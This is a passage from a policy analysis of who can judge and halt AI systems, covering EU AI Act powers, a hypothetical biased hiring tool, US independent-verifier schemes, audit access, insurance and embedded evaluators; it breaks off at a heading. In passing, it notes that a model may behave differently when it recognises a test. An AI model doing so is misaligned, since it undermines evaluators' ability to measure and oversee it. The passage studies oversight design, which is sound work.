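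The June halt lasted less than 30 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The 72-hour check would have mattered more. If it had started when Lutnick sent his letter, reviewers would have reported by Monday evening. If they had confirmed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, they could have asked for the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online.

Such speed requires experts who already know the models. Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But CAISI has only about 30 staff, and the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, can dismiss its leaders at any time. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its funding, so they could tell a cabinet secretary that a threat was not real.

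## The EU AI Act: judging and stopping powers divided by law

The US government halted Fable 5 under an export law, and the department that ordered the halt also tested the repair. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, divides such powers among several bodies. Negotiators took more than three years to agree on a final text, partly because they disagreed about its scope and enforcement, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the law.

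Many of the EU AI Act's rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

### Seven roles

The Act calls the developer a provider. The term also covers a company that has somebody else build a system and then sells it under its own name.

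| Role | What it judges | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whether its own system is high-risk and, usually, whether it meets the rules | Its own product |
| Deployer | Whether its use of a system may cause harm | Its own use |
| Human overseer, whom the deployer appoints | Individual outputs | One output, or the running system |
| Notified body, an outside certifier | Certain systems before they go on sale | A sale, by refusing or withdrawing a certificate |
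| National market surveillance authority | Systems on sale or in use | Sale and use in its own country |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | General-purpose models, and certain products | Those products across the EU; models only through a Commission request |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | Signs of danger from general-purpose models | Nothing |

National authorities will conduct most investigations, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (JD Supra, *The EU AI Act*). The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot act on its own warning.

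The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to products based on a general-purpose model when the same company builds the model and sells the product, with exceptions for medical devices and several other categories. The office now also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects one of these products can only ask the AI Office to intervene, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will, whereas California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits.

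### Certification before sale

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare decisions and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI in a product covered by these laws is generally high-risk if it has a safety function and the product needs outside assessment.

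The provider first judges whether its own system is high-risk. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must document its assessment, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request. Systems that profile people can never use the exemption, which rules it out for most software that scores job applicants or borrowers.

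The provider of a high-risk system must then check that it complies. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this alone by reviewing its own quality controls and technical file, then signs a declaration and starts selling. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that may need a notified body, and their providers can still certify themselves if they fully apply the official European standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product law. The hospital's triage tool would probably count as a medical device and need a notified body, but a hiring tool would not need one.

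The Act limits outside assessment, at least at first, and relies on providers instead, because existing certifiers had experience with product safety but little with risks such as discrimination. This is reasonable for a new field, but it means a hiring tool can reject thousands of people before anyone outside the company has examined it.

Simple software may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Horizon and Robodebt followed fixed rules that people had written, so the Act probably would not cover either.

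### Independence rules and two exceptions

Where the Act does require a notified body, that body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, market or use high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgment. A public body, the notifying authority, approves and monitors notified bodies. The officials who assess a notified body may not also decide whether to approve it. National authorities must act independently and without bias, and governments must give them enough money and qualified staff.

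These rules come close to the strongest degree of separation, although the provider usually chooses and pays its notified body. There are also two notable exceptions.

The first concerns systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions. When these need outside certification, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024). An authority could therefore certify a police face-recognition system and later have to judge a complaint about it. *Withrow v. Larkin* offers little support for this arrangement, because the Court distinguished cases in which a decision-maker reviews its own earlier decision. A public certifier may be better than a private one for sensitive police systems, but a different authority should handle the complaint.

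The Omnibus created the other exception. If a product under the AI Office's supervision needs outside certification, the Commission is responsible for both that assessment and enforcement after the sale. It must delegate the testing to a notified body, which partly separates the two jobs. But the Commission also wants to promote European AI, so its missions conflict, though less severely than the Atomic Energy Commission's did.

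### A hiring tool under suspicion

Suppose a Dutch retailer uses a tool that ranks job applications. A German software company first put it on sale in 2028, after the hiring rules took effect. In one year 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The tool shortlists 200 of the men (20 per cent) and 120 of the women (12 per cent).

If the tool treated both groups alike, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.16 × 0.84 × 2/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The actual gap of 8 points is almost five times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the men may have had more relevant experience, which the retailer cannot easily check because the German company holds the test results.

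The retailer can act before settling the question. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay (European Commission's *Article 26*). The word "may" sets a low threshold, and these figures probably meet it. Reporting directly to the authority also helps because it avoids the kind of delay that kept Cruise's cars running.

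The weakness is that the retailer itself decides whether the duty to suspend applies. Reporting the gap could invite discrimination claims, so its managers have a motive to find an innocent explanation. They have less freedom than the wording suggests, because an authority could later decide that they had reason to suspect harm and ignored it. Breaching deployers' duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. But a fine comes too late for people the tool has already rejected. The duty to suspend also covers only harm from using the tool as instructed, and ignoring the instructions would break a different rule.

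*Article 20* then requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the system breaks the Act. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of use at companies that already have it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with whoever reported the risk.

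Here too, the company decides whether the trigger applies to it. The German firm might conclude that the men were better qualified and that its product works. The Post Office and Fujitsu were in a similar position whenever a sub-postmaster disputed a shortfall. But in the German case, the authority already has the retailer's report and need not accept the firm's conclusion.

### The authority's 15 working days

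If the Dutch authority has sufficient reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must evaluate the tool under Article 79. It can demand the technical file and training data, and in some circumstances the source code. If the tool breaks the Act, the authority must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days (European Commission's *Article 79*).

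That limit applies only to the provider's response, and the evaluation before it has no deadline. Unless the matter is urgent, the provider also gets at least ten working days to comment before the authority issues the order. The provider might therefore not have to comply until 25 working days, or five weeks, after the evaluation ends. The retailer has suspended its own use, but other employers could keep using the tool throughout.

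If the provider does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the tool in the Netherlands and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the decision counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must take appropriate measures too. If another member state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the decision was justified. The authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

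This procedure is much fairer to the company than Lutnick's letter was to Anthropic, because the authority has to give reasons and allow a reply. It is also slower, and the lack of a deadline for the evaluation is hard to justify. The law could, for instance, give the authority a month to publish a provisional finding and still let it take longer over the final one.

Like the other instruments that Perez surveyed, the Act sets few conditions for returning a suspended system to use. Article 26(5) does not state when the retailer may switch the tool back on, or whether anyone has to agree. If the provider makes a substantial change, the tool needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider of a hiring tool carries that out itself, so the company that built the faulty version could certify the repair. A sensible remedy would be independent validation whenever a deployer has suspended a system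 over suspected harm.

### The rejected applicant

The retailer must tell a woman whom the tool ranked low that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people. Under Article 86, she also has the right to ask the retailer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*).

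She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone else with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work (Springlex's *Article 85* (2024)), but the article does not entitle her to a ruling on her own case. Neither article gives her a new decision or compensation, so she would have to seek those from a court or another body, probably under equality or data protection law. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that the right to an explanation may have limited practical effect, partly because it is overshadowed by a similar right in the EU's data protection law.

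Still, the Act addresses part of what went wrong with Robodebt, because a European complaint goes to a body that can take the system off the market. That body decides for itself when it has "sufficient reason" to investigate, as no fixed number of complaints forces it to.

The retailer must keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a discrimination dispute, because people may discover the discrimination only when they compare experiences long afterwards. Josephine Hamilton waited more than thirteen years to clear her name. Keeping applicants' data indefinitely would create privacy risks, but a provider or deployer that knows of a complaint should have to keep the relevant entries until the complaint is closed.

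An equality body could help the applicant, because it can obtain documents the Act requires. Since the Omnibus, it must send such requests to the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the company if necessary. The body keeps any separate power to ask the company directly, but if it has none, its access now depends on how quickly the authority responds.

### Stop buttons, market bans and models

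The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) has a narrower purpose than any of these orders. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the deployer's human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and leave them in a safe state. At the retailer, pressing the button might stop the ranking and leave the remaining applications for staff to read. It would not recall rejections already sent, and the tool would keep running at other companies.

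The deployer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act does not protect a recruiter who presses the button over a manager's objections. Perez adds that the Act does not define what counts as a safe state. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for asserting that human oversight works without clearly defining what that requires, which leaves the definition to the bodies that write technical standards. Standards that require only a button would do little to protect the recruiter.

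Market withdrawal is a legal order that works even if the product has no stop button. The order can cover every copy in the authority's country.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models reaches even further, because hundreds of companies may build hiring tools, tutoring software and customer service agents on one model, and withdrawing it could disable all of these products. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission's *Article 93*). The AI Office can first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in them legally binding.

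Under the article, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" to request measures against a systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole EU, but it can request withdrawal if this is only "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal is the strongest measure, so it should have the clearest trigger, even though general principles of EU law would still require a proportionate response.

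Strictly, the Commission requests withdrawal and can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request, although Constantin describes this as a power to require withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*), so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These are good safeguards for a penalty, but they make fines a slow way to enforce an emergency halt.

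For products under its supervision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, about €2.7 million a day for the same company. Article 101 sets no comparable daily rate for models.

Even a company that complied at once would remove the model only from the European market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, so it would have been poorly suited to OpenAI's incident in September 2026, which involved an unreleased research model. A recall also could not reach every copy of a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

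### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission powers and fines over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| National investigations and orders (Article 79) and complaints (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
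| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including the stop button, suspension and provider correction | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's staggered start dates leave some rights with little effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the right to an explanation as applying since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. A retailer could argue that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk before then. A rejected applicant can already complain to an authority, but the authority cannot yet enforce the high-risk rules against the tool.

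Article 79 already has some uses because its procedure also covers banned systems and breaches of the Act's transparency rules, according to the preamble in Springlex (2024). A hiring tool used to read applicants' emotions from their video interviews would probably fall under the existing ban on emotion recognition at work. An authority could also act against an app that has broken the ban on fake nude images since 2 December. For banned practices, other countries have 30 days to object instead of three months.

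Older systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting the rules until it changes the design significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply, but private employers have no deadline. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. The EU could have prevented this by setting a deadline for private companies too.

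The European Commission has so far relied more on discussion than on formal enforcement of the model rules. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". It reports that the AI Office has held these dialogues with providers since 2025 and may use formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. No request to withdraw or recall a model had become public by early December 2026. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported on draft procedures for inspecting models' source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

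Private dialogue can solve a problem faster than a legal case, and companies may speak more openly. But outsiders cannot tell what the AI Office asked for or whether a company refused. The Omnibus requires the office to publish its binding decisions about products. A short public summary of each concluded dialogue about a model would show whether this approach works.

### The technical file

Every authority in this system depends on what the provider wrote down. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must compile a technical file with the contents that Annex IV prescribes. For the hiring tool, it would include:

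- the tool's purpose, versions and instructions
- its main design choices and what it tries to optimise
- where the training data came from and how staff labelled it
- signed and dated test reports, including results on possible discrimination
- known limits, including accuracy for particular groups
- the risk assessment, later changes and a plan for monitoring the tool in use

The Dutch authority could use this file to check whether the company had compared men and women with similar experience before selling the tool. It would also need the logs to find out why one woman ranked low.

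The Act keeps documentation proportional mainly by requiring the full file only for high-risk uses. Smaller firms may also supply the same elements in a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option beyond small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

Company size is a poor measure of harm. A firm with 40 employees could sell a hiring tool that screens a million people a year. US bank guidance, which scales records to a model's importance to the bank, has a similar flaw. The simplified form may be adequate if it shortens descriptions but keeps the test results intact. It would be better to base the level of detail required on the number of people a system affects.

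Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties because they cannot foresee every use. They must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 91* (2024) allows the Commission to demand this documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model directly. This matters because a provider's documentation can contain only the tests it thought to run and chose to record.

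### The argument about burden

Companies complained that the Act was too costly to follow, and EU lawmakers partly agreed. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were late. Most European companies are small, and a firm without a compliance department may pay for a technical file with money it would otherwise spend on testing. Without the standards, it would also have to guess what the authorities wanted to see.

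Still, an authority cannot judge a system without the file, and the Act gives this as the file's purpose. If the Dutch authority had only the hiring tool and the retailer's complaint, it would have to reconstruct years of design decisions, probably by asking the people whose work was in dispute. A test report that the company signed before the sale is also better evidence than an explanation it writes after a complaint. The sub-postmasters' case depended on records that Fujitsu had made while Horizon was running.

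The complaint is a good reason to postpone the rules until companies know what the file must contain, but a much weaker reason to do without the file, since a competent developer should already have most of the test results and design records. The permanent exemption for older designs therefore seems more harmful than the delay.

The Omnibus also made a smaller cut that is hard to defend. A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must still enter it in an EU database, but no longer has to include a short summary of its reasons. The provider must write the full assessment anyway, so leaving out the summary saves very little work. The entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, such as performing a narrow procedural task, and authorities can still request the assessment. But a journalist, a rejected applicant or a competitor can no longer read in the database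 why the provider thinks its system meets that condition.

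## Outside verifiers: who chooses them and who pays

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that needs outside certification usually chooses and pays its notified body. Several American states are planning a larger role for private checkers, which they would license as independent verification organisations. These organisations could bring expertise that governments lack, but they could also compete to please the companies they check.

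In the basic scheme, the state decides what outcome it wants, for example that a hospital's triage tool ranks no more than 1 in 100 chest pain patients dangerously low. It then licenses verifiers that can show they know how to measure this. The developer hires one of them to test the tool and write up its findings. The findings go to whoever can act on them, such as a regulator deciding whether to intervene, a court hearing an injured patient's claim or an insurer setting a premium. The state keeps checking the verifiers and can withdraw a licence.

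### Hadfield's and Ball's reasons

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls her version of the scheme regulatory markets. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments face two problems with AI. The first is a technical deficit, meaning that legislatures and agencies cannot turn their goals into precise technical rules quickly enough. Governments therefore rely on industry standards, which creates a democratic deficit because engineers and companies end up making choices about values. Their example is a 2021 international standards document that offers statistical measures of bias in AI. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators, who answer to the public, decide what counts as discrimination.

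In a regulatory market, the government would choose the outcome and private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve it. A private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples their transactions and tests their AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and the public sector is unlikely to build them. Developers, including Jack Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have to buy these services, and the private regulators could penalise violations.

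Dean Ball, a policy writer, prefers a voluntary version called private governance. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it, a developer that met the standards of a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning behind both versions: agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

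The shield from lawsuits that Ball proposes as a reward might persuade companies to take part without a mandate. But a lawsuit finally led to the disclosure of Fujitsu's error log, and another led the Australian government to seek the legal advice that ended Robodebt. A broad shield would make such lawsuits rarer, so the verifier would have to be good enough to replace them.

### Connecticut's pilot

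Connecticut will run the first American pilot. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. The pilot's legal basis takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. Developers can choose whether to take part.

The act names broad kinds of harm, such as personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy. Each organisation applying to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with its own measures and targets, and the department approves or rejects the applicant. Two verifiers could therefore hold similar triage tools to different limits. This gives verifiers more freedom than Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organisations, suggests when it says that the state sets safety goals in the pilot and the verifiers work out how to test for them.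 Hadfield has praised the pilot, but this freedom fits badly with her argument about democracy, because a private body makes the first proposal about how much risk the public should accept.

If somebody sues a verified developer over an injury or property damage, the developer can show the court its verification, provided that the claim concerns a risk the verifier checked. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The protection is much weaker than Ball's shield, since the court can still hold the developer liable.

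The pilot gives nobody the power to halt a model. A verifier can suspend a model's verification, and must have a procedure for reassessing the model after a material change. The state's consumer protection commissioner can suspend a verifier, for instance if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was meant to check for and the verifier's methods were at fault. In either case, the developer could keep selling the model. The act requires verifiers to have policies on conflicts of interest, but does not stop developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers.

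The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it begins. Verifiers must first apply, win approval and find willing developers, and injury lawsuits often take years. The evaluation will probably show whether companies wanted to join, but not whether verification made their models safer or helped a court.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026, and say it creates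 a framework for licensing verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. AI Frontiers reports that a version that would have shielded developers from lawsuits failed.

### Separating payment, testing and judgment

Kalkar and colleagues support outside verification but think that these laws are arriving before the institutions they need. They propose to separate the work as follows:

- Lawmakers and standards bodies write the rules, but do not evaluate systems.
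- An oversight body licenses the verifiers and inspects their work, but does no evaluations either.
- Companies pay into a compulsory fund. A separately governed administrator chooses the verifier and pays it.
- Verifiers supply evidence. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it.

Verifiers could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Evaluators who own shares in a company, or whose close relatives do, would not work on its systems. The administrator would pay verifiers for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A company could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

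The proposed funding model is based on existing systems. American drug companies, for example, pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they might benefit from a compulsory fund. Still, their plan would restrict evaluators considerably and let the oversight body suspend or dismiss bad ones.

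### One disputed finding

Suppose the law requires outside verification of triage tools, and the administrator assigns a verifier with medical expertise. Before testing starts, the verifier records a plan to run 2,000 past chest pain cases through the current version of the tool. Under the plan, the tool passes if it ranks no more than 20 of them (1 per cent) dangerously low.

Suppose a verifier asks a software company for its error data. The company offers a summary and says the full data would reveal trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would send this disagreement to an arbitration authority, a neutral body whose decisions on access are final and legally binding. It could order the company to show the data in a secure room where nobody can make copies. If the company still refused, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence, so the company could not pass by withholding information.

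The verifier then finds that the tool ranked 46 patients, or 2.3 per cent of the sample, dangerously low. The company replies that nurses had left gaps in the notes for 30 of them. Excluding those cases leaves 16 failures, or 0.8 per cent of the original sample, so the company claims a pass.

This dispute concerns a finding, so it goes to a panel rather than the arbitration authority. The fund's administrator appoints one or more licensed verifiers who took no part in the first evaluation, and pays them from a protected reserve. The panel might decide that gaps in the notes are normal in a busy emergency department, so a tool for that department has to handle them. The company could then correct the tool, and the original verifier would test it again, including for new faults caused by the correction.

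If the company rejects the panel's opinion, the disagreement stays on the record. The oversight body sees the full report, and a regulator or court would too if the tool needed corrective action. The public gets a short statement of the result and its limits. A regulator with the legal power could then order the hospital to stop using the tool.

This is much fairer than letting the company review complaints about its own product. But the proposal sets no deadline for the panel and no rule about whether the tool may run in the meantime. A company could gain months of sales by disputing a correct finding. The regulator could prevent this by requiring nurses to check every chest pain ranking until the panel reports. The administrator also appoints the original verifier and the panel that reviews its work, and may not want to learn that it chose the verifier badly. An outside body such as the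 arbitration authority would be a better choice to appoint the panel.

### What the auditor needs to see

Even a well-chosen verifier needs evidence. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that a verifier who sees only what the developer shows would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They also describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency failed to supply it credibly, completely or on time. Even a government may be unable to explain an AI system it has bought if it has no right to the system's records.

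*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed demands for access. It calls for auditors to interview staff and see non-public information about a model's internal workings and training, and about the company's use of computing power and safety decisions. The depth of access should match the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to provide. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

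Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At the next level, auditors need more private information and examine the whole company, including models that only its employees use. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today cannot rule out that a company has hidden something important.

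To keep auditors independent, the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit firms. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. An audit would expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

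Current practice is far from this standard. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it explained how its evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen reports scored zero, and the average was 0.15. The scores measure disclosure, so they do not show that the evaluations were biased, but readers had no way to check.

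Brundage and colleagues also have ties to disclose. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the auditing institute AVERI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Two of the insurer's employees contributed to the paper. These ties are a reason to be careful about who gets the auditing work, but they do not weaken the argument for access.

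### Shopping for a lenient verifier

AI Frontiers objects that under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one. Competition among verifiers, which Hadfield expects to improve the tests, could therefore make them easier to pass.

Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities built from mortgages, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the ratings, many of which proved badly wrong when house prices fell. The government recognized the agencies, and they were separate companies from the banks, but neither fact protected them from commercial pressure. Boeing's certification staff faced a different kind of pressure because they worked for the manufacturer.

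Licensing verifiers limits leniency if the state inspects their work and closes the bad firms. But an inspector may not discover that a verifier was too lenient until a system causes harm, and the verifier will have kept its customers in the meantime. Taking the choice of verifier away from developers deals much earlier with the incentive to be lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that this works comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

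About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, as back-checks. In the second year, these auditors could earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. This modest reduction came from changing how auditors worked, without stricter pollution limits.

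The trial strongly supports taking the choice of verifier away from AI developers. Suppose one of three licensed verifiers is lenient. A developer that can choose will hire the lenient one every time, but under random assignment it will get that verifier only a third of the time. Back-checks also make leniency risky for the verifier. Because the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

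AI is also harder to measure than smoke. Two engineers can use the same instrument on the same chimney, but evaluators often disagree about which test shows that a model is dangerous, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. However, a second team can repeat a test on a saved copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Back-checks could therefore work well for AI if the second team gets the same access as the first.

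The small number of qualified people is a greater obstacle. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and frontier developers' staff often move in the same circles and think alike about risk. Random assignment helps little if every available evaluator would miss the same risks.

Honest reports mattered in Gujarat partly because they went to a regulator that could penalise or close plants that polluted too much. A verifier in Connecticut could be just as honest but have less effect, since the developer may only lose its verification over a bad finding.

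### Insurance as a check

AI Frontiers would replace the developer's chosen verifier with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money, so it would have reason to inspect the model carefully and charge reckless developers more. Insurers have often improved safety this way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that American fire codes come mainly from an association that fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896.

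If the law barred a developer from running a frontier model without insurance, an insurer could halt the model by cancelling the policy. The law would need to specify how quickly cancellation took effect and what the developer had to show before it could buy new cover.

But insurers lack the loss data they need to price AI risks, as CSIS points out. Fire insurers, by contrast, could learn from thousands of fires a year. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2 million. Several years without a disaster would be consistent with either probability, so the insurer could not tell from experience which premium to charge.

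Policy limits weaken the incentive further. If the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss at the higher risk would be $1 million a year, while society's would be $20 million. The insurer would have little reason to spend money preventing damage above its limit. Liability insurance also doesn't cover harms that nobody can successfully sue over, even serious ones.

Insurers also compete for customers, so they can underprice a risk to gain business or reward policyholders for completing a checklist while real problems stay hidden. A carefully written law could reduce these dangers by focusing on catastrophic harm and preventing developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. It could also encourage a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers. These companies would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to report a careless competitor.

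Insurance would be a useful addition to verification but a poor replacement for it, because the insurer would still need independent experts and access to the model. It would help because the insurer would choose those experts with its own money at risk, whereas a developer may only want a certificate.

### Embedded evaluators

The largest AI companies have started to invite outside evaluators in without waiting for a law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that independent evaluators work inside frontier companies, and that the companies coordinate checkpoints as their models become more capable. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator proposal.

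According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. This could be an improvement, because outside testers have often had little time and incomplete information. An evaluator inside the company could study a model during development, which is when both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 occurred. The evaluator could also ask staff why they dismissed a warning, which testing a finished model would not reveal.

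Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation on 18 September. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company. Under the rules Kalkar and colleagues propose, Anthropic would not choose its evaluator. Anthropic seems to accept the principle, since its June policy framework called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

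In October, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Kalkar and colleagues reasonably call this vague, because it leaves open who decides how much access is enough. They also report tensions over whether evaluators may publish their findings. If evaluators need the company's permission to publish, they can still help it fix problems, but they cannot give the public much assurance.

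The scheme also gives evaluators no power to halt a model. They can warn the company, which decides whether to stop. Perez observes that Amodei's proposal and the endorsements leave open the legal and practical conditions for stopping a system already running. Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft bill that would connect an evaluation to government action, but only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold is a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a faulty triage tool or a biased hiring tool would fall far below it.

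### The White House Accord

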